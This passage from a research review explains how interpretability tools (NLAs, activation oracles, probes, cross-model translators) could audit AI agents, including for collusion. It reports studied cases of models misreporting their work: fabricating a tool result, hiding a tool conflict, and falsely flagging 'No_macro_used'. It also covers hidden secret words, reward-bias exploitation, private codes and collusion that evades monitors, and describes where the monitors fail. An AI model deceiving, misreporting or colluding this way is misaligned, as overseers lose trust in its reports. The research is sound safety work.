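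*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a related weakness. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in an NLA's explanations, one at a time, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a separate check, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test misses as much, the true share would be nearer 8%. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less well than the general subject, so many of the details in the explanations may not have been in the activations.

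Dingeto trained NLAs in small artificial worlds where he knew exactly what each activation should contain. In all five ordinary training runs, the two parts of the NLA developed a private code, in which the reconstructor relied on false statements that the other part had learned to use as signals. When he replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the other part's output, most of the effect of the false statements disappeared, but the effect of the true statements remained. Denamganaï found little sign of such a code in the released NLA. When an outside model reworded an explanation, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it did when the explanation was replaced with one of another conversation. Auditors can use both checks on any NLA whose reconstructor they have.

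### What NLAs get wrong

An auditor can compare an NLA's claims about the input with the input itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract and check such claims. They describe the rate of false claims as substantial, and it stayed about the same throughout training. Most of the false claims were related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. If an explanation of the finder's activations mentions "a blue mug in the top drawer", the auditor should trust the general idea of something in the furniture more than the colour or the drawer.

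Repetition helps to separate true claims from false ones. The researchers had the NLA explain the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final explanation were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in earlier ones. To see how much this could help, suppose that half of all claims are true, and that 60% of true claims recur but only 20% of false ones do. Among recurring claims, the share that are true is then

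(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

These rates are invented. Real explanations of neighbouring tokens also come from the same verbalizer and similar activations, so the verbalizer can repeat a mistake, and ten mentions of a drawer don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

The reconstructor gives a weaker signal. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

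These checks don't directly cover claims about what the model is thinking or planning, because the input can't confirm them. Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the error rate for checkable claims next to each explanation and treating that rate as the minimum to expect for the other claims. They also want NLAs to put claims about a state's purpose in a separate field, marked as hypotheses until an experiment on the model supports them. An auditor would then see "cup, drawer, study" in one field and "intends to conceal the cup" in another.

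### Blind spots and confidence in oracles

An oracle can fail to report something that is plainly present. Bersia and Gaintseva expected that an oracle trained on one particular subject model would become better at reading it. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide different words, then trained an oracle on the activations of each. The effect was clearest for subjects that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the secret-word task:

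| The oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A subject hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A subject hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Probes could still find the word in the activations of oracles that failed to name it, but the oracles' later layers suppressed it. The oracles may have learned to ignore the word because it was in every training example and so never helped them choose between answers. The effect was smaller for subjects trained to refuse all questions about their secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

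An oracle trained on the finder might similarly miss a concern that is always present in the finder's activations, such as avoiding cracked cups. If the oracle doesn't mention cracks, the auditor should not conclude that the finder is unaware of them. The auditor could check by asking an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model, or by running a probe for cracks.

The auditor also needs to know how much to trust an answer. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to estimate this in their secret-word test. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so an oracle that is 80% confident and right 80% of the time has an error of zero. *Separation* is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. A separation of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling them apart. The ranges cover the four oracles.

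| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Score each of the 20 possible words | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Ask 20 times and measure agreement | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability the oracle gives its answer | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability it gives the label "very high" confidence | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

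The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were useless as a guide to their beliefs. One oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer about the same secret word, but when the researchers asked it repeatedly, it gave the right answer 75% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time.

The oracle was also more accurate when given a list of possible answers, choosing the right word 53% to 65% of the time, compared with 22% to 43% when it wrote freely. In free text it often produced a generic word such as "secret" or "password". But a list helps only if it contains the right answer. If the finder believes the cup is in the garden and the auditor lists only rooms, the oracle will still choose a room. An auditor looking for an unknown motive can't write a list that is sure to include it, so agreement between repeated answers is the better guide.

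Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question raised or lowered their own oracles' test scores by about 10%. Asking the same question in several ways would reveal some of this instability.

### Better readers and more readable models

Bazzani and Mossing's ordinary NLA read only layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but it did better on six secret words when given activations from an earlier layer. So they trained a version that receives activations from 28 layers at once. This version was better at finding those words and at noticing concepts they had inserted at layer 12. On their other tests, it did about as well as the ordinary NLA or better.

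They also tried rewarding the verbalizer for true claims about the text and penalising it for false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate, but made the verbalizer somewhat worse at detecting inserted concepts. Using the same rewards throughout training made the explanations vague and heavily hedged, since such claims are rarely false.

Longer training did not reliably help. In the first 100 training steps, scores rose on every test that Bazzani and Mossing followed. Over the next 400, the NLAs got better at revealing secret words but worse at revealing the period of a book or the method a model had used to solve a maths problem, even though the reconstruction score kept improving. The verbalizer probably dropped details useful to an auditor to make room for others more useful to the reconstructor. A developer who stops training when reconstruction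 is best could therefore release a worse auditing tool, and should test it on auditing tasks during training.

Averaging activations over many tokens lets an auditor cover a long log with less compute, but the best number of tokens to average depends on what the auditor is looking for. When a tool was broken in one test, Qwen3-8B made up the result without admitting it. Signs that it knew this appeared throughout the invented passage, so averaging over part of the passage made them easier to detect. The secret words showed up mainly at the start of a response, so averaging diluted them.

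Dingeto changes the subject model instead of the reader. His method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors while the subject is training. Each predictor tries to read a chosen fact from one layer, and the subject is penalised when the predictor fails:

total loss = language loss + *w* × prediction loss

where *w* sets how much readability counts. For the finder, the chosen facts might be the locations of household objects. After training, an auditor fits a new probe, because the subject and the original predictors could have adapted to each other.

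In the artificial worlds, new probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, new NLAs stated them correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. Language performance hardly changed. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Probes for 8 or 64 chosen words scored 0.95 to 1.00 at separating texts that contained a word from texts that didn't, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. But a new NLA stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time.

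The probe was also harder to fool than the reconstruction score. Dingeto edited explanations to contain lies but still get good reconstruction scores, which removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. A probe on the RECAP-trained model still separated lies from true statements with a score of 0.95, while the same kind of probe on the ordinary model scored 0.51, close to guessing.

Such a probe can stop working when the model is trained further. In one of Dingeto's experiments, the probes' accuracy fell nearly to chance within 1,500 more training steps, although the information was still in the model. A simple conversion between the old and new activations restored the probes without new labels. An auditor who keeps a probe for the cup would have to make that conversion, or fit a new probe, each time the finder's maker updates the model.

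RECAP works only for facts the developer chooses in advance, so it would not reveal a motive nobody thought to list. It also makes information readable without making the model rely on it, so an engineer would still have to change the finder's record of the cup's location and see whether the finder goes to a different room.

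## What one agent can establish about another's knowledge

Suppose the washer is now the auditor. Before it crosses the house to fetch the cup, it tries to establish what the finder has seen, how sure the finder is and whether it has left anything out. What the washer can learn depends on how much of the finder it can inspect. Each row of this table adds to the access in the rows above it.

| What the washer can see | What it can establish | What it must take on trust |
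|---|---|---|
| Actions and messages | Whether the finder's statements fit together, fit its actions and fit facts the washer can check | That the finder reports what it knows and leaves out nothing important |
| Written reasoning | What the finder wrote down before it acted | That the writing includes whatever decided the action |
| Activations | What information is present at particular moments | That the activations are the finder's and the reading is accurate |
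| Weights | What the finder would do with other inputs, and whether changing an internal state changes its actions | That the running finder uses these weights, and that the record of its inputs is complete |

### Questions and observations

If the washer can see only the finder's messages and actions, it can test the finder with questions it already knows the answers to. For example, if the finder claims to have searched the pantry, and the washer was there this morning, the washer can ask what is on the top shelf. Twenty correct answers in a row would still leave some doubt, because a finder that answers 14% of such questions wrong has about a 5% chance of getting all twenty right. The result also applies only to similar questions.

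The washer can also ask about the same thing in different ways. If the finder first says it found the cup in the desk drawer and later says it never opened the desk, at least one statement is wrong. Consistent answers prove less, since an agent can repeat the same mistake.

An agent's actions are also evidence of what it believes. Suppose the washer thinks there is a 50% chance that the finder believes the cup is in the study. A finder with that belief would go to the study first 90% of the time, and one without it 30% of the time. If the finder goes to the study first, the probability that it holds the belief rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. But this inference depends on knowing what the finder wants. If its charger is in the study, it might go there first 90% of the time with or without the belief, and the washer would learn nothing about the belief from seeing it do so.

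A correct message can still mislead a partner. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. A partner that saw only this answer could wrongly conclude that the tool worked. Explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this.

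In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. A partner that trusted that line would be wrong, but reading the rest of the script would reveal the macro. The washer should likewise check the finder's work directly when it can, for example by opening the drawer.

### Asking an agent about its own state

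Some questions are about the finder itself, such as how sure it is or why it left the cup in the drawer. Its answers are most useful if it has *privileged access*, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes as a way of knowing one's own mental states that differs from how others know them. Without this access, the finder can only guess from its own words and actions, and the washer could make the same guess from a transcript.

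The evidence for privileged access is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model was more accurate. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models need less training data to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model. But Song and colleagues found that a model's judgements about grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than another model's judgements did.

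Some apparent self-knowledge is a guess that anyone who read the model's output could make. In one study, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains that the model generally reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

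A stricter test puts a known state into the model and asks about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models:

1. He recorded a model's activations for a prompt written in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. The difference represented "all caps".
2. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations.
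3. He added the difference to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds that they almost never reported a thought when none had been injected.

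In this test, a "yes" was therefore strong evidence of an injection, while a "no" was only weak evidence against one. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model reports 20% of injections with no false alarms. After a "no", the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. Lindsey also warns that models may make up the other details in their reports, and that injection is unlike anything that happens in ordinary use.

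Injecting a concept into a model's activations can also change whether the model describes its output as intentional. When Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. An auditor that asks an agent "did you mean to write that?" can therefore get a false answer if someone has tampered with the agent's earlier activations.

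Critics have questioned what such tests measure. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises studies in which models detected an intervention far more reliably than they identified what it was. Injection can also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. A model may also detect an anomaly without being able to distinguish whether it is in its activations or its input.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a test that avoids the problem with yes-or-no answers. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words, or at none, and the model had to answer with the right label or "none". The text was the same either way, and only the first token of the answer counted. These are averages over six ways of labelling the words:

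| Model | Found the right word (chance is 10%) | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

The researchers used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the rates would probably be lower for concepts in general. The choice of labels also affected the results. When they were digits in shuffled order, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none.

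Zou and colleagues also found that models can fail to report a state even when they contain the information. One small group of attention heads (the parts of a layer that look up earlier tokens) influences whether the model reports an injection, and another helps select the position. Resetting the first group to its undisturbed values made the models answer "none" more often, even when the second group still carried the position.

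In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state representing pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a reader could still detect it at the point where the answer formed. But when questioned, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

Training can narrow this gap. The researchers in the pain study trained the model to name the state without error. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of training raised detection of injected concepts to as much as 95.5%, and correct naming to 71.2%, on concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. A low score without such training may therefore underestimate what a model could report, but a model that can name planted states may still be unreliable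 about states that arise in ordinary work.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this introspection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) favours a modest account in which the injected information persists and later processing uses it to answer, with no special capacity for self-monitoring. For the washer, the label matters less than whether the finder's reports change when its state changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

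### Reading an agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If the washer can read the finder's reasoning, it may find things that the finder left out of its message, such as "the cup looks cracked, so I'll leave it here". But the finder's decision may also depend on something it didn't write down.

To test for such omissions, researchers plant a hint about the answer in a prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. If the model chooses the hinted answer much more often than without the hint, the hint must be influencing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces. It also describes a 2023 experiment in which models saw examples where the first option was always right, then tended to choose the first option in new questions.

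Written reasoning can also be right when the answer is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a fault they call "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 repeatedly answered 48 to a maths problem although its written calculations kept producing 24. The researchers had suspected that the model had memorised wrong answers from its training data. A partner that read only the calculations would have expected the model to answer 24.

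The washer can therefore learn more from what the finder writes than from what it omits. If the finder's reasoning mentions a crack, the washer has a reason to inspect the cup, but the finder may also have noticed a crack without mentioning it. The washer could run its own hint test by putting a false but harmless note about the cup's location in the shared log. If the finder follows the note without mentioning it, the washer learns that the finder's written reasoning can omit things that affect the finder's actions.

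### AI auditors with access to activations

The subject in the auditing test described earlier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited supposed biases in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared different kinds of access for the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the subject, and in some runs it could also use NLAs, search the training data, or use sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many separate features.

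The auditor succeeded if its report established that the subject knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Listing odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched their own judgements of 22 reports. They also changed the rubric to give credit for evidence from the subject's internal states, because an earlier version had undervalued that evidence.

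| Training data the auditor could search | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12% to 15% success with NLAs, and under 3% without |
| Only the first stage, which included the invented documents about reward models | Search alone worked well, and NLAs did not help |
| All stages | NLAs raised the success rate |

The success rates in the first row come from Anthropic. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the subject to show one of its habits and then ran the NLA across the response. Some of the NLA's explanations described the habit as a case of "known reward model biases", most often at the token that marks the start of the subject's reply. Sparse autoencoders found features for particular habits but did not reliably help the auditor find the underlying motive.

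Auditors sometimes did worse when they had access to more training data. Those with all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected the problem to start there. Those with data from only the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately.

Audits without training data succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time. If the runs were independent, ten of them would have a 72% to 80% chance of at least one success. But the washer would then have up to ten conflicting reports and no grader with the right answer.

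The researchers also chose the NLA's layer after earlier work had found a related feature there, an advantage the washer would lack. The washer would also need to be careful with details, because NLA claims are right about 64% of the time for general topics but only 24% for specific quotes or numbers, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*.

### What access to the weights adds

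The NLA in this experiment began as a copy of the subject, so building it required the subject's weights as well as its activations. But an auditor may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs appear to work on other versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully.

If the washer had the finder's weights, it could run a copy and test it as often as it liked. To find out whether the finder left the cup because of a crack, the washer could give the copy the same record without the crack and see whether the copy picked up the cup. It could also train the copy to report particular states, as in the injection experiments, or change an activation and see whether the copy went to another room.

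These tests show how the copy behaves with the record the washer gave it. If the real finder also read a message that is missing from the record, its beliefs may differ from the copy's. The maker may also have updated the finder's weights since supplying them.

### When the two agents use different models

Activation oracles are normally fine-tuned copies of the models they read, so a washer that runs on Qwen would need a translator to read a finder that runs on Llama. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a method, called UAV, that lets one model answer questions about the activations of several others. Here the finder's model would be the subject and the washer's the reader:

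1. The finder's model reads a short text, and the software copies its activation for one token.
2. A trained adapter converts this activation into *soft tokens*. These are lists of numbers in the form that the washer's model uses for words, but they don't have to correspond to actual words.
3. The software puts the soft tokens in front of a question, such as "Where is the cup?"
4. The washer's model answers without seeing the original text.

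Training has two stages. The first stage trains only the adapter, using about 469,000 texts. The reader has to use a single activation to reproduce the text that the subject had read, up to 64 tokens. The second stage trains the adapter and a small set of extra weights in the reader together on about 951,000 questions and answers. For a new subject, the researchers can repeat both stages or keep the reader's extra weights and train only a new adapter.

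They tested the method on 1,500 questions and scored answers with ROUGE-L, which compares each answer with a reference by finding the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. A score of 1 means a perfect match. These are the scores for reading Llama-3.1-8B:

| Reader | Facts | Classification | Main idea | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.295 | 0.286 | 0.264 | 0.286 |
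| Qwen3-4B, trained in both stages | 0.265 | 0.289 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-4B, with only a new adapter | 0.240 | 0.277 | 0.266 | 0.257 |

Reading across models lowered the overall score by 0.012 with full training and by 0.029 with only a new adapter. Most of the loss was on questions about facts. Some of the loss may be due to the reader's size, since Qwen3-4B has half as many weights as Llama-3.1-8B. As readers, Qwen3-8B scored 0.283, almost the same as Llama reading itself, and Qwen3-14B scored 0.296.

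Even so, a model reading its own activations was not very accurate. ROUGE-L can hide this, because "the bottom drawer" scores 0.67 against a reference of "the top drawer". Two other models therefore graded 50 of the factual answers that Qwen3-4B gave about its own activations. They rated 64% to 70% at least partly right about the topic, but only 24% to 30% about the details. For the washer, inaccurate readings are a bigger problem than the loss in translation.

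The questions were also about text the subject had just read. The earlier study of privileged information showed that a reader can answer such questions by recovering the text, without learning what the subject believes.

Another approach converts the finder's activations into the washer's own format, so that the washer can use probes it already has. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, call their version MATCHA. It takes the finder's activation for the last token of a prompt at every layer and works like this:

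1. For each layer of the washer's model, MATCHA gives every layer of the finder's model a weight. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the prompt.
2. It uses these weights to blend the finder's layers. If three layers have activations of (2, 0), (0, 4) and (6, 2), and their weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the blend is (1, 2).
3. A trained network converts each blend into an activation for the washer's model.
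4. The washer applies its own probe to the result.

In symbols, the converted activations are

*Z* + *F*(*Z*), where *Z* = α(*X*)*XW*

Here *X* contains the finder's activations, one row per layer, and α(*X*) contains the weights for blending them. The matrix *W* resizes the blends to the length the washer's model uses, and *F* is a small network that corrects the result. To train MATCHA, the researchers ran both models on the same prompts and reduced the squared difference between the converted activations and the washer's own.

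MATCHA, which converts one model's activations into another's, was tested on all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with about 1 to 8 billion weights. On new prompts, the nearest match to a converted activation was the receiving model's own activation for the same prompt 81% to 85% of the time, on average. Matching each layer with a single layer at the same relative depth achieved 69% to 76%. MATCHA also did worse when limited to one source layer for each target layer, which suggests that information in one layer of a model may be spread over several layers of another.

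The researchers then transferred probes for detecting when a model is about to answer a trivia question incorrectly. The transferred probes scored 0.658 to 0.693 on average, depending on the relative sizes of the models, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means perfectly separating wrong answers from right ones. Comparing these scores with those of probes trained directly on the models being read would show how much the transfer reduced accuracy.

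MATCHA's training goal creates a problem for audits because it trains the converter to produce the activations that the washer's model would have had after reading the finder's prompt. If the two models would draw different conclusions from that prompt, a perfect converter would give the washer the conclusion its own model would have drawn instead of the finder's. The washer could learn what the finder had read but might miss a disagreement about what it meant. A test of this would use prompts that the two models interpret differently.

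MATCHA needs a separate converter for each direction between each pair of models, while UAV needs one adapter for each subject model and layer that a shared reader examines. Sudakov and colleagues note that their method works only on open models, or on closed models if the provider runs it. If the finder's maker rents its language model from a company that returns only text, the washer can use neither method.

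### What a mutual audit would need

In a mutual audit, the finder and the washer could each check the other. Someone would have to supply the activations, and both their accuracy and their selection matter. If the finder's software selects which moments to share, it could leave out the one when the finder noticed the crack. To prevent this, the software could save activations throughout the job, and the washer could then choose which ones to examine.

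The washer would also need evidence that the activations came from the model controlling the finder. A signature shows who sent them, but the sender could run a second, better-behaved model and sign that model's activations. If the washer had the finder's output matrix, it could test whether the last-layer activations would make the finder's actual messages likely. This test would catch a careless substitution, but not one that altered only the activations from earlier layers. To catch that, the washer would have to recompute every layer, as described earlier for caches.

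Agents that share a model may also share its mistakes. Suppose each robot's model mistakes a cracked cup for an intact one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same cup 1% of the time. If they run the same model on the same image, both could be wrong 10% of the time, and the audit would find no disagreement. A different model may make different mistakes, but translating between models can add errors, and the auditing robot may report its own knowledge as the other's. Checking the cup directly avoids these problems.

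Sharing an agent's activations risks exposing private information. The first stage of UAV's training teaches a reader to reconstruct text from a single activation, so access to the finder's activations could reveal part of a private conversation the finder overheard. The finder's maker could run the probe itself and send only the answer about the cup, but the washer would have to trust that the maker had run it honestly. A third party that both makers trusted could run the probe instead, but it would see the activations.

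Activation converters can also carry harmful changes. Sudakov and colleagues used MATCHA to transfer an intervention that made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A washer allowed to read the finder's activations should therefore not be allowed to change them.

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It controlled both the models and the NLAs, so it could supply the activations itself and keep them private. The NLAs for Opus 4.6 began as copies of that model, so their errors were not independent of the model's own. Both audits were one-way checks by the developer and did not test whether two working agents from different companies could audit each other.

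## Auditing what a group of agents knows

An auditor could examine three robots one at a time, read each correctly and still miss something the group knows. Suppose the finder knows that the cup is in a blue box, the washer knows that the blue box is in the car, and a gardening robot knows that everything in the car goes to the recycling centre at noon. Together, these facts imply that the cup will go to the recycling centre at noon, but no robot knows this. If the auditor asks each robot whether the cup is about to leave the house, each can honestly answer that it doesn't know. A probe for that conclusion should not detect it in any robot's activations.

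### Pooling the facts

The conclusion is distributed knowledge because it follows only from the three robots' combined knowledge. Suppose each of the three facts is independently as likely to be true as false before anyone looks, and the cup goes to the recycling centre only if all three are true. There are then eight equally likely situations, and each robot's fact rules out half of those that remain.

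| Facts available | Situations left | Chance that the cup goes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12.5% |
| Any one robot's | 4 | 25% |
| Any two robots' | 2 | 50% |
| All three robots' | 1 | 100% |

Averaging the three robots' estimates gives 25%, so the auditor has to combine their facts instead. If each robot keeps its facts as text, the auditor can put them all into one prompt and ask a fresh model the question. Li and colleagues did this in the HiddenBench tests described earlier. The difference between the score of a model given all the facts and the score of agents with only their own facts shows how much the answer depends on pooling.

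If the facts are only in the activations, the auditor has to read them one by one, and the chance of an error grows with each reading. If each reading has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, three readings are all right only 51% of the time. The auditor also needs a question to start from, because three robots with 100 facts each have a million possible combinations of one fact from each robot, and most of those combinations yield no useful conclusion.

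An auditor that pools the facts learns something none of the robots knew, so it should not report that they knowingly let the cup go. The robots may never work it out themselves. Babu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that human groups talked much more about facts everyone had than about facts only one member had. The auditor therefore has to check separately whether the robots have exchanged the facts and drawn the conclusion.

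### Turning several scores into one decision

Sometimes the auditor is looking for the same property in every agent. For example, it may want to know whether some of them are secretly working together against the operator's wishes. It can then combine their probe scores:

1. Copy the activations of every agent and run the same probe on each.
2. Standardise the scores, so that honest agents average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.
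3. Turn the scores into one number, called a group statistic.
4. Raise an alarm if that number is above a threshold.

One possible statistic is the highest score in the group. Another is the scaled sum, which is the sum of the scores divided by the square root of the number of agents. For honest agents with independent scores, this division keeps the standard deviation at 1. A third statistic is the highest scaled sum among all pairs of agents.

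Here are three sets of scores for five agents. The thresholds assume that honest scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Scores | Maximum | Scaled sum | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| *Threshold for about 1% false alarms* | *2.9* | *2.3* | *3.1* |

Each statistic raises an alarm in only one of the three cases. The maximum works when one agent stands out, the best pair when two agents are unusual, and the scaled sum when every agent is slightly unusual. An auditor that doesn't know how many agents are unusual can't tell which statistic to use.

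It could instead search all 31 subgroups, from single agents to the whole group, but more comparisons make a high number more likely to occur by chance. A threshold of about 3.4 keeps false alarms at 1% or below, and the search then detects all three cases. But it would miss five scores of 1.2, whose scaled sum of 2.7 would set off an alarm under the simpler rule.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, connect this problem to statistical theory. If an auditor knows exactly how scores are distributed with and without collusion, the best test compares how likely the observed scores are in each case. If the auditor doesn't know which subgroup is colluding, Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and doubt that one exists.

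The agents' scores are also unlikely to be independent, because the agents read the same conversation. If the scores of any two honest agents have a correlation of 0.5, the scaled sum passes its threshold about 9% of the time instead of 1%. An auditor should therefore set thresholds using real groups of honest agents.

Checking a group repeatedly causes a similar problem. If each of 100 independent checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy in which each check produces an evidence value that averages at most 1 when the agents are honest, whatever happened before. The auditor multiplies these values together and raises an alarm if the product reaches 100. Values of 5, 4 and 6 would trigger an alarm, since their product is 120. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the checks continue.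 The researchers left large-scale tests for later.

### A test on agents with instructions to collude

Rose and colleagues trained their probes on 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. In one version of each scenario, two of the agents had secret instructions to steer the vote, and in the other all four were honest. The researchers kept only the 36 collusion runs in which the pair coordinated and both voted as instructed. They trained a separate probe for each of four open-weight models.

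They then applied the probes, without retraining, to a four-player card game. Two players secretly coordinated in 20 of the games, and none did in the other 20. The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a randomly chosen game with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen game without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
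|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Average of the top two scores minus average of the others | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Classifier using four summaries of the scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using all the agents' activations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Similarity between the agents' activations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00, but choosing it requires first seeing how all five methods did on the card game. An auditor who used the same method for every model would score 0.77 or lower on at least one of them. The best average for a single method is 0.94.

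Results from the committee task would not have helped the auditor choose a method. Four of the methods scored 1.00 on every model. The fifth, similarity between activations, scored lowest on GPT-OSS-20B, at 0.91, but was the only method that worked well on that model in the card game. Luck alone doesn't explain the high scores, because with 20 runs of each kind, the best of five useless and unrelated methods would average only about 0.61.

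Language models that read only the conversation did worse unless they were shown what to look for. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of the 20 collusion runs after seeing examples from the committee task, and all 20 after seeing examples of collusion in the card game. It raised no false alarms in either case.

The probes were less reliable on six other kinds of task, including code review and stock analysis. The best method for each model averaged between 0.72 and 0.93. The lowest average, for GPT-OSS-20B, covers only three of the six tasks because the model produced no usable collusion runs in the others. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of collusion runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. In groups of eight Qwen agents with two colluders, no method scored above 0.64 on these tasks, although all five methods remained nearly perfect on the card game.

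### Coordination without instructions

Agents may also cooperate in harmful ways without being told to. In one of Rose and colleagues' tests, two agents reviewed each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it for a proper check. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, by the researchers' count. Claude Sonnet 5 found an agent mentioning the coordination, when justifying its verdict or reflecting on it, in only two of those 229 rounds.

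The probes transferred only partly to this setting. The classifier that used all the activations scored 0.73, and similarity between activations scored 0.64. The other three methods did no better than guessing. The researchers say the agents may simply have shown poor judgement, in which case there was little coordination to detect.

A second study, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), found much more evidence in the text. It used episodes published by the team that designed the reviewing task. A classifier that looked only at which words appeared scored 0.89, while the study's own probe scored 0.50. The paper reports that the agents discussed the collusion openly in their messages. The two findings may be compatible, because Rose and colleagues generated their own episodes and their count of two covered the agents' justifications and reflections.

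### Detecting an instruction or a decision

In Rose and colleagues' committee scenarios, the colluders had secret instructions and the honest agents did not. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction, without detecting what an agent had decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and a note saying that they had declined. These agents then refused to take part.

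A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method scored 0.46 at telling colluders from these refusers, no better than guessing. When the researchers included refusers in the training data, the score rose to 1.00. But it fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and recomputed the activations, so the probe had mostly been detecting that text.

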